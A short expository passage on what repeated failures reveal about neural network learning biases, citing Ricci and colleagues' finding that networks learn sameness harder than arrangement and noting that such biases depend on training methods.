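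Repeated failures can also show what is hard for an architecture to learn, even if it isn't impossible. Ricci and colleagues' networks found sameness harder to learn than arrangement, even with the same images. That difference still stands, but the later successes show that it depends on how the networks are trained, so a report of such a bias should name the training methods under which it appeared.
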